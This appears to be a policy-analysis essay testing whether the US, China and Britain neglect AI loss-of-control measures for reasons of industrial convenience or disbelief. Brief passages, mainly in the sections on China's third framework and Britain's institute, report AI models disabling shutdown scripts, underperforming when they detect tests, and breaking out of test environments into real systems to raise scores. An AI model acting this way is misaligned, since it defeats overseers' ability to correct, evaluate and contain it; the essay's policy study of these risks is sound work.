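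Companies would lobby against restraint even if China had no AI industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how some advocates spread the story of a race with China out of sincere worry, and others to get government contracts or looser rules. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Lobbying and concern for the US lead over China usually favor the same policies, so cases where they conflict are more informative. Chip controls protect the lead but reduce Nvidia's sales, so a government that relaxes them to please Nvidia is not putting the lead first.

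Finally, people may find it hard to imagine something that has never happened. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 respondents, they concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, cause more concern. There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. An engineered plague is also hard to imagine, and Rode and Ditto found that making the effects of climate change seem closer usually did little to change people's attitudes.

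### Five predictions

The convenience explanation leads to five predictions that plain disbelief either does not make or makes less strongly.

| What convenience predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Governments adopt loss-of-control measures that hardly affect their lead and avoid those that would shrink it | They refuse even the cheap measures, or they accept the costly ones |
| They also neglect misuse measures that restrain their own side | They accept costly limits at home against terrorists but refuse similar limits against loss of control |
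| Governments with less at stake in the race say and do more about loss of control | The stakes make no difference, or the leading countries do the most |
| A serious incident changes officials' words more than it changes restraint | Strict limits follow quickly, or officials do not change their words either |
| Governments take up a credible offer of reciprocal restraint | They turn down an offer that is easy to verify and would preserve their lead |

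A government certain that developers would never lose control of AI would not pay for even cheap precautions, but most doubters are not certain. An official who puts the chance at one in a thousand could sensibly fund some safety research and refuse an expensive pause without considering China. The fairest comparison is therefore between measures that cost about the same and seem about equally useful, but differ in their effect on the country's lead in AI. If a government spends a billion dollars on research into controlling AI but rejects a waiting period that would cost its companies the same amount, concern for the lead is a likely reason.

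How a government handles misuse at home is probably the best of the five tests, because the danger stays the same and only the remedy changes. A government that fears terrorists with AI ought to care about published model weights as well as smuggled chips. If it pursues the smugglers and ignores the weights, doubts about loss of control cannot be the reason. The reason could be lobbying, since developers that publish their models would fight restrictions, or the government might think restrictions pointless while Chinese companies kept publishing.

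Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by calling for restraint, and it may gain from a slowdown among the leaders if it is trying to catch up. But it may also have a stronger tradition of regulation or different scientific advisers, and either could explain its policy. A single government that lost interest in loss of control as its own AI industry grew would be better evidence of political convenience. Laws should also count for more than speeches, especially laws that apply to companies the country hopes to keep.

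A serious incident should weaken disbelief in loss of control because it provides better evidence. If officials then start to talk about the risk but still don't restrict developers, doubt no longer explains their inaction well. Laws can take years to pass, so some delay would occur under any explanation, and it helps to compare the response with the same government's response to misuse of similar severity. Motivated disbelief makes the result harder to interpret, because officials who dislike the remedy may describe the incident as ordinary hacking or a faulty product. They would then change neither their words nor their policies, which is also how officials who doubted the risk without such a motive would behave.

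An offer of reciprocal restraint mainly tests the futility version. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested arguments about AI on Americans. Some conservative men worried that if the United States limited itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, as we would expect if they objected only to acting alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that governments would respond in much the same way, and that cooperation is realistic once the leading countries understand the risks of a race. An official who accepts those risks and still refuses a well-verified deal must have some other objection, such as pressure from industry or a hope of pulling further ahead.

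The offer has to be verifiable and fair to both sides, because a government could have good reasons to reject a vaguer one. Agreeing to talk also differs from accepting restraint, since a government that thinks loss of control is nonsense can attend a meeting about it while giving up almost nothing.

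## What the United States adopted, sorted by risk and by cost to its lead

Two of the five predictions concern how a government treats its own developers. If concern for the lead drives policy, the US government should have accepted precautions against loss of control that would barely reduce the lead, and refused those that would reduce it substantially. It should also have neglected measures against misuse when they restrained American companies. The table sorts the main federal measures and proposals since 2022, with their status in early December 2026.

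| | Little cost to the American lead | Some cost to the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Chip controls (in force, looser for China since 2025, partly tightened in November 2026); protection of model weights from foreign theft (an export control dropped in 2025, a presidential memo in force); voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical misuse (running) | Reporting duties for developers (2023, revoked in 2025); limits on open-weight models (never adopted); holding back unreleased models (reported, but unpublished); a pause in cryptography research (reportedly requested in 2026) |
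| Loss of control | Research on interpretability and control (recommended in 2025); US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons (2024, not binding) | Licensing, speed limits and pauses (proposed since 2023, none adopted) |

A measure has a cost to the lead if, by itself, it would reduce America's AI lead over China. Chip controls can therefore cost Nvidia billions of dollars and still belong in the first column. Several of the other placements are debatable.

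Any sensible government adopts measures that barely affect its lead before ones that would shrink it, so a full first column and an empty second one would prove little. Comparing the rows is more informative. If the United States accepts a smaller lead to protect against misuse but not against loss of control, it probably takes misuse more seriously. If it refuses to give up any of its lead in either case, the likelier reason is that it wants to keep that lead.

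### The grounds for the chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issued the first broad chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and the bureau presumed it would deny most applications. The bureau wanted to keep China from using "advanced computing for its military modernization, including nuclear weapons development", or for intelligence and surveillance. Its examples of such uses included faster military decisions, jamming, and the design of hypersonic missiles.

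All of these are misuse by a rival state. The rule also contains controls for "anti-terrorism" reasons, but they apply to exports to Iran, Syria and North Korea, all of them states. The bureau cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as one of its grounds, and said it meant to limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for purposes contrary to American interests. It did not cite AI escaping its developers' control.

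The Biden administration tightened the controls three more times. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security updated its restrictions on chips and manufacturing equipment, partly to make the equipment controls work "more effectively", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Texts of New Chip Export Control Rules* (2023). The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the equipment controls to more equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended chip licensing to most of the world and controlled the export of model weights for the first time.

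### When trade came before the lead

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the rule was meant to create a "trusted technology ecosystem" that would keep advanced AI from foreign adversaries. The Trump administration objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class access.

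Chip sales to China itself followed a similar course. In April 2025 the administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit within the American limits, and three months later it let them resume (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

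The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider each application for chips up to roughly the H200's level instead of presuming denial. The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received
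- the buyer will screen remote users
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave

A limit of half the American volume is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Chinese buyers could have 500,000, and CSIS thought the next American frontier clusters would have 300,000 to 500,000 chips. By Astral Codex Ten's estimates, direct sales to China would reduce the American lead far more than any safety rule under discussion in 2025.

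The bureau justified the relaxation as necessary to preserve "the United States' technological superiority", much the same reason it gave for refusing such sales in 2022. Selling chips arguably serves that aim by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. But if the same aim can justify both a ban and its relaxation, a rule's stated purpose is weak evidence of how it will affect the US lead.

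In November 2026 the government tried to speed up some chip exports while restricting others. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of the bureau had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The same bureau then issued an emergency rule against Chinese use of American chips in other countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the rule restricts sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on.

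Johnson connects the November rule with growing concern about hacking and bioweapons, but the bureau's own text is about preventing companies from "countries of concern" training advanced models. The timing also suggests embarrassment. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned in a scandal the week before. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), the scandal heightened fears that China was renting Nvidia chips through data centres in Southeast Asia.

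These decisions fit poorly with the usual version of the convenience explanation. A government that put its lead above everything else would not sell its rival hundreds of thousands of good chips. The decisions fit better with a broader version, in which officials avoid burdening powerful American companies, whether chipmakers or model developers. Rivalry also cannot be the whole explanation, because two administrations that faced the same rival chose very differently.

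### Cheap protection: weights and voluntary tests

The diffusion rule's control on model weights applied only to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A company needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, but it could publish an equally capable model worldwide without one. This distinction makes some legal sense because American export law generally doesn't restrict published information, but it makes very little sense as protection against terrorists, who would much rather download a free model than steal a guarded one.

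Withdrawing the rule removed that control, but the aim remained. In June 2026 President Trump sent national security agencies a memo telling them to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the memo also told them to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. This security protects the US lead and helps prevent misuse, at some expense to the companies.

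Most testing for misuse goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, which urged Washington to keep the institute working on technical failures as well as misuse, whatever it was called. The group compared looking only at misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the safety of the plane.

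The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI that June and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told CAISI to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Leading developers have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the focus of those tests in almost the same words the department used. The government has also given CAISI a part in research on loss of control, but its main job is to address misuse.

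The word "demonstrable" sums up the belief explanation. Officials said they would deal with dangers that someone could show them, which was a defensible reason in 2025 for putting biology and hacking first.

The dispute over pre-release review is a better test because the burden changed while the danger stayed the same. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May 2026. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives, and signed a weaker version on 2 June (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump ai executive order* (2026), from the news aggregator techyes, adds that he had worried the first draft could "get in the way" of competing with China. That draft would have had companies volunteer their models 14 to 90 days before release, while the final order asks for up to 30 days.

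Both versions were voluntary, and both dealt mainly with hacking, a danger the administration plainly believed in. Concern for the US lead, or for the companies, still cut the longest review period by two thirds. This is fairly direct evidence for the second prediction, although the order went ahead only twelve days late.

### Limits at home against misuse

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they used mainly biological data. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office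 in January 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful".

The reports probably did little harm to the lead. Developers were mostly running the tests anyway, and Astral Codex Ten estimated that somewhat stricter rules would make an American model about 2 percent smaller. The duties belong with the measures that hurt the lead only if one accepts the administration's opinion of them.

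They covered loss of control as well as misuse. The order defined the models of concern by three examples of what they might do: help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. When Trump revoked the order, he ended the only general federal duty on developers for which loss of control was a stated reason.

Open-weight models are the clearest case of neglect. The Biden administration studied them, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised monitoring the risks but not restricting the models for the time being. The July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, recommended actively supporting open models. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and said that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become standards around the world.

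The government that sent inspectors after smuggled chips also encouraged companies to give away model weights. Disbelief in loss of control cannot explain this, because the danger from open weights at issue here is misuse. Rivalry explains it quite well, since American officials did not want the world to build on Chinese models. But the government could have chosen the same policy because open models benefit researchers and small companies, or because a ban would be weak unless China joined.

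### The secret reviews

The June 2026 order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing. It sets up classified cyber benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic spying agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the framework "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery supported it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the White House announced a further order and an accord with industry in September, the vice president still praised working with companies over regulating them.

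Practice seems to have become stricter than the orders. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the framework as de facto licensing and noted that the government had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several".

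If this is accurate, the United States has restrained its own developers more than it admits. Under the convenience explanation, we would expect the opposite, that officials would talk about safety but do little. An administration that had campaigned against regulation may have found it embarrassing to regulate. The secrecy also makes the reviews hard to sort by risk. The benchmarks measure hacking ability, which suggests a concern with misuse, but a model that is good at hacking is also more dangerous if it escapes, and nobody outside the government knows why it held particular models back.

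### The request to pause cryptography research

The most surprising entry in the table is a request to pause research on breaking encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an earlier *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted the two companies to stop, and then to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

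The NSA disputes the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (8 December 2026). The accounts of a request come from unnamed sources, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied.

If the NSA did ask, that is good evidence against a simple convenience explanation. The burden fell on the leading American developers, in a field with obvious military value, and China had not promised to do the same. Officials who always preferred remedies that burden foreigners would have told the companies to break Chinese codes as quickly as possible. The actual officials seem to have accepted a setback to American research because the companies had brought them convincing evidence of a specific danger, as the belief explanation predicts.

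This case is ambiguous, because one fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the results. Research that a rival can steal may add nothing to the US lead, or even reduce it, so the pause could have been meant to protect that lead. Confining the work to a small team near the NSA would also keep a valuable capability under American control. And one branch of mathematics is a small part of what these companies do, so the request is weak evidence of whether Washington would accept a general slowdown.

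This suggests that having an adversary matters separately from how much a measure would reduce the US lead. The government could picture who would use a method for breaking encryption. To address loss of control, it would have to ask the same companies for the same kind of pause without being able to name an enemy, and there is no sign that it has made such a request.

### What Washington did about loss of control

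The Action Plan acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), on control, and on making models harder to trick. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds long-range military research, would lead the programme with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan gave the programme no budget. It argued that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, so better understanding would allow wider use. The programme fits the first prediction because it would not reduce the US lead and may extend it.

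The other example is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that policy in 2022 and had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so the statement did not require it to give up any freedom it wanted. The statement is a real but very limited form of reciprocal restraint. It is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems.

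Proposals that would slow developers down have all failed so far. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the largest training runs for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories did not pause, and governments did not step in. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. He cited a model that could copy itself and escape "into the wild" as an example of a dangerous capability. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system in September, but Congress did not pass a licensing law. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead.

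The 2024 framework by Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would also have required a licence to release a frontier model, but only to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. Congress did not adopt it either. Licensing failed whether its supporters cited rogue AI or terrorism, which suggests that the burden of licensing was the main obstacle.

The federal government has also tried to limit state regulation of AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against what the White House calls a "costly compliance regime" of differing state laws. Bills now before Congress would bring back mandatory approval and allow limits on how fast AI advances, but none has passed.

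### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any such restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might endanger military systems. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one in September 2026. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

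The dispute does not fit either row of the table. Government surveillance of Americans would be misuse, but the misuser would be neither a terrorist nor a foreign state. An autonomous weapon might attack the wrong people because somebody ordered it to or because it malfunctioned. For both surveillance and autonomous weapons, the remedy restrains the US government, which rejected it, much as the second prediction suggests.

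But the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier setting them. Its directive on autonomous weapons had already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The designation also fits poorly with the aim of protecting the American lead, because it discourages the armed forces and their contractors from using the models of one of the strongest American developers.

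### How far the table supports each explanation

A policy's effect on the American lead clearly matters. Licensing failed whether it was justified by misuse or by loss of control, Trump weakened a review of hacking risks because it might slow the United States in the race, and officials promoted open weights despite the risk of misuse. The convenience explanation accounts for these decisions, while simple disbelief in loss of control does not. But "convenience" has to include what is convenient for American companies, because the chip sales to China show that the government does not always put the lead first.

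Yet the type of danger also matters, even among measures that would have little effect on the US lead. For misuse, these measures include binding rules, licensing officers and an established testing programme. For loss of control, they consist of an unfunded recommendation and a sentence about nuclear weapons. Washington could have done more about loss of control without harming its lead, such as putting a billion dollars into control research or offering China the safety methods that Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing. The scarcity of such measures suggests that protecting the lead was not the only obstacle and that policymakers also doubted the risk, possibly because they had a motive to doubt it.

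A lack of suitable institutions could also be part of the reason. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for weaknesses. Because the NSA's work includes breaking codes, it will naturally look for what an enemy could do with a model.

How well each explanation does depends a good deal on where the measures go.

| Measure | Another defensible place | What the move would change |
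|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Loss of control, little cost | The thin cell would contain a major policy, and convenience would look much stronger |
| 2023 reporting duties | Loss of control, little cost | The government would have scrapped a cheap precaution, which favours disbelief |
| Secret model reviews | Loss of control, some cost | The empty cell would no longer be empty |
| Cryptography pause | Misuse, little cost | The best evidence against convenience would disappear |
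| Nuclear statement | Neither row | Only a research recommendation would remain in its cell |

The first move has some support in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a report from a Washington defence think tank. The report lists loss of control among the technical causes of AI catastrophes and argues that such catastrophes are especially likely to begin in China, because the Communist Party is pushing AI forward while censoring news of accidents. On that view, keeping chips from China is a precaution against a foreign developer losing control of its AI. The controls are in the misuse row here because the Bureau of Industry and Security did not give this reason for them in 2022. The same report treats AI in nuclear command mainly as a matter of fitting AI into complicated systems, and on that reading the nuclear statement would not belong in the table.

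Judging how much a measure would hurt the lead is harder still. If we rely on officials' claims, the convenience explanation can hardly fail, since officials say most things they reject would hurt the lead. Independent estimates avoid this circularity, but by those estimates the reporting duties did little harm to the lead, so revoking them counts against the explanation under the first prediction. With only about a dozen entries, two or three such classifications can change the result. In a fairer test, people who did not know which measures had passed would read the texts and judge the danger and the harm to the lead before anyone looked at the outcomes.

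## Whether China, Britain and the European Union treat loss of control differently

The third prediction of the convenience explanation is that governments with less at stake in the race will say and do more about loss of control. China is behind the United States but close enough to hope to catch up. Britain is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. The European Union's best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is much smaller than the American leaders. China therefore has more at stake than Britain or the EU, so the explanation predicts that it will say and do less about loss of control than either.

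China, Britain and the European Union all address loss of control in official documents or research, but only the EU has imposed duties on developers specifically because of it.

### Three Chinese frameworks

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy points out, so the title of a Chinese policy rarely shows whether the policy addresses accidents or attacks. The word for loss of control, *shikong*, is more specific, and officials have used it increasingly since 2024.

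Loss of control appears mainly in documents from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, which is under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The committee issued its first AI safety framework in September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an edition from a European standards project, explains that the framework was part of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. The committee could not rule out that future AI systems would obtain resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

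The second framework, from September 2025, added that a system might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing these things. It also made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap". He thought the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

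*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the committee proposed keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages and having "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These would help with a system that visibly malfunctions, but less with one that has already copied itself to other computers, which is the danger the committee described. The second framework also covers misuse. It warns that terrorists could get knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI systems, and recommends keeping such sensitive material out of the training data.

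TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete about loss of control. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself and calls for vigilance because progress may outrun human foresight and control. It also describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. Others broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which sounds very much like the OpenAI incident of July 2026, although TC260 names no company.

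The third framework still favours AI and calls promoting innovation the first priority. It also lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. This puts Washington's trade policy in the same chapter as models that resist being switched off, and *anquan* easily covers both.

### The guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a translation. The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone. The user always has the right to know what the agent is doing and to overrule it.

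How strictly the state supervises an agent depends on what the agent is for. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can demand registration, testing and product recalls. In entertainment and office work, companies will mostly assess themselves.

The guidelines list "loss of operational control" alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks and tampering with algorithms, so the phrase probably refers to an agent that malfunctions or exceeds its permissions, not one that seeks power. In a question-and-answer session translated by Sinocism, a CAC official mentioned agents' "behavioral loss-of-control" together with privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. Most such cases would count as "deviation", the mildest of the three grades that Stix and colleagues proposed.

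The Straits Times describes the guidelines as requiring developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. The Geopolitechs translation is milder. The passage, in a section on better development tools, calls for tools that detect abnormal behaviour but sets no deadline or penalty.

The ministries also wanted more agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) links the guidelines to "AI plus", the national plan to spread AI through the economy. Just over two weeks earlier, Beijing had blocked a foreign purchase of the Chinese agent company Manus. PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* interprets the block as a sign that Beijing now considers agents strategically sensitive. A government that regards agents as a national asset has some reason to regulate them lightly.

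### Xi Jinping on human control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the official English text (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Near the end of the speech, he asked for constantly improving measures "to forestall loss of control".

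In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that she believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. In January he had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general. But she cautions that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for Chinese technology. She sees no clear sign that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about AI systems whose goals differ from their developers'.

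*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents Xi's speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and the memo collects statements that make China look willing to coordinate. Xi did speak of preventing loss of control, but he did not describe how it might happen or say how likely he thought it was.

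### What Chinese developers must do

None of the three frameworks is law. The third is a benchmark that regulators may use, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The binding duties on Chinese developers come from other rules:

- AI services for the public must pass a government security review and register before launch, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.
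- Companies must label content that AI has generated.
- Providers of human-like companions must offer a mode for minors, watch for emotional dependence and bring in a person in an emergency. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that some large platforms suspended their role-play features while they reviewed them.

A developer can apparently meet all of these duties without showing that its model would stay under control. This may change, since China tends to turn guidance into standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft plan of technical standards four months after the first framework, and that some of the standards, those on labelling, were in force within about a year.

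A general AI law would be a more obvious place for such a duty. The government announced one in 2023 but then seemed to lose urgency, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the government to have the power to suspend AI projects that threaten human survival, but admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a general law is needed. In 2026 the State Council again called for faster progress on AI legislation.

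The existing duties show that Beijing will restrict its own AI companies when it dislikes what their products might do. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding rules so far. A general reluctance to burden domestic companies therefore cannot explain why China has issued only guidance on loss of control.

Doubt that loss of control is likely soon is a better explanation. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. AI Safety in China reports that it gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, judging the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots, which are much less severe but already happen, got a higher priority. According to Geopolitechs,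 many Chinese experts also think that American scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap its computing power, credit and access.

This is good evidence for the belief explanation, but the think tank's parent ministry promotes the AI industry, so its doubts could partly reflect that interest. Content rules are also a weak test of how much China would sacrifice in the race, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss certain political subjects may be just as good at mathematics or programming. A long wait before the next training run would hold back all of a model's abilities.

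### An adversary in Beijing's account

Chinese officials also associate AI risk with an enemy. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in a CAC journal. Martin lists the six risks Chen identified (political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI), and loss of control is not among them.

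Chen cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, and warned that such capabilities put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. His first concern was political rumours, which he accused "hostile forces" of using AI to produce cheaply and in bulk. He considered this a threat to the political system.

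This is the American warning about Chinese hackers with the countries reversed, and the proposed remedy is the same. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen describes AI as a new arena of great-power rivalry and wants China to make a leap in its overall AI capabilities. The businessman Zhou Hongyi had already argued in June that China needed its own equivalent of Mythos. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave solely in American hands. Zhou founded the security company 360, so he may have had a commercial interest as well as a patriotic one.

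Chen does not treat every enemy as a rival state. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises an April editorial in which he listed terrorism and the technology contest between great powers as separate threats to China.

The day after Chen's article on AI appeared, the CAC released the third framework, which lists loss of control as a core risk. The same regulator had published two different accounts of the danger within two days. The obvious difference is who wrote them. Chen is a spy chief, whose job is to look for enemies, while the framework was written by engineers on a standards committee, who are used to looking for faults. The NSA is in much the same position as Chen's ministry, so part of what looks like a national framing may depend on which agency produced it.

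### Why talk of control may suit a country that is behind

China's interest in human control could be both sincere and convenient, because an American slowdown would give China time to catch up. Chinese officials lose nothing by warning that frontier AI is dangerous as long as most of it is developed in California.

Some of the language supports this suspicion. Immediately after calling for human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase that Chinese officials commonly use against American export controls. The third framework objects to the controls more openly. Both documents combine a precaution that would apply to everybody with a complaint about the policy that holds China back most.

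But a government that only wanted its rival to slow down would have welcomed American proposals to slow down. When Amodei called for slower AI development, Chinese state media attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic because he also wanted to preserve the American lead.

Open-weight models are a better test because precaution would require China to give something up. The second framework contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their dangers, including criminals training "malicious models". It proposed only to strengthen the assessment of flaws that spread from one model to others, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. In July 2026 Xi again encouraged open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees a rare opportunity for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few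 cheap, open alternatives.

China has therefore made nearly the same choice as the United States, for nearly the same reason. This matches the second prediction, which holds in both a one-party state and a democracy with a powerful technology lobby.

### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy noted that the institute would now focus on harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech are no longer part of its remit.

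The phrase reflects the misuse frame because it implies that a harm matters only if there is a culprit. Read strictly, it should also have removed loss of control from the remit. The Center for AI Policy feared this and warned that Britain was neglecting systems that deceive people or resist being shut down.

Britain's AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on the subject. The institute tests whether models can carry out simplified AI research and whether they can copy themselves from one computer to another in a simplified setting. In July 2025, it also launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

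In August 2026 the institute published results about both American and Chinese developers. On 4 August it released a report on unsanctioned behaviour by OpenAI and Anthropic agents during its cyber tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The same month it also reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had got around the limits of one of its test environments.

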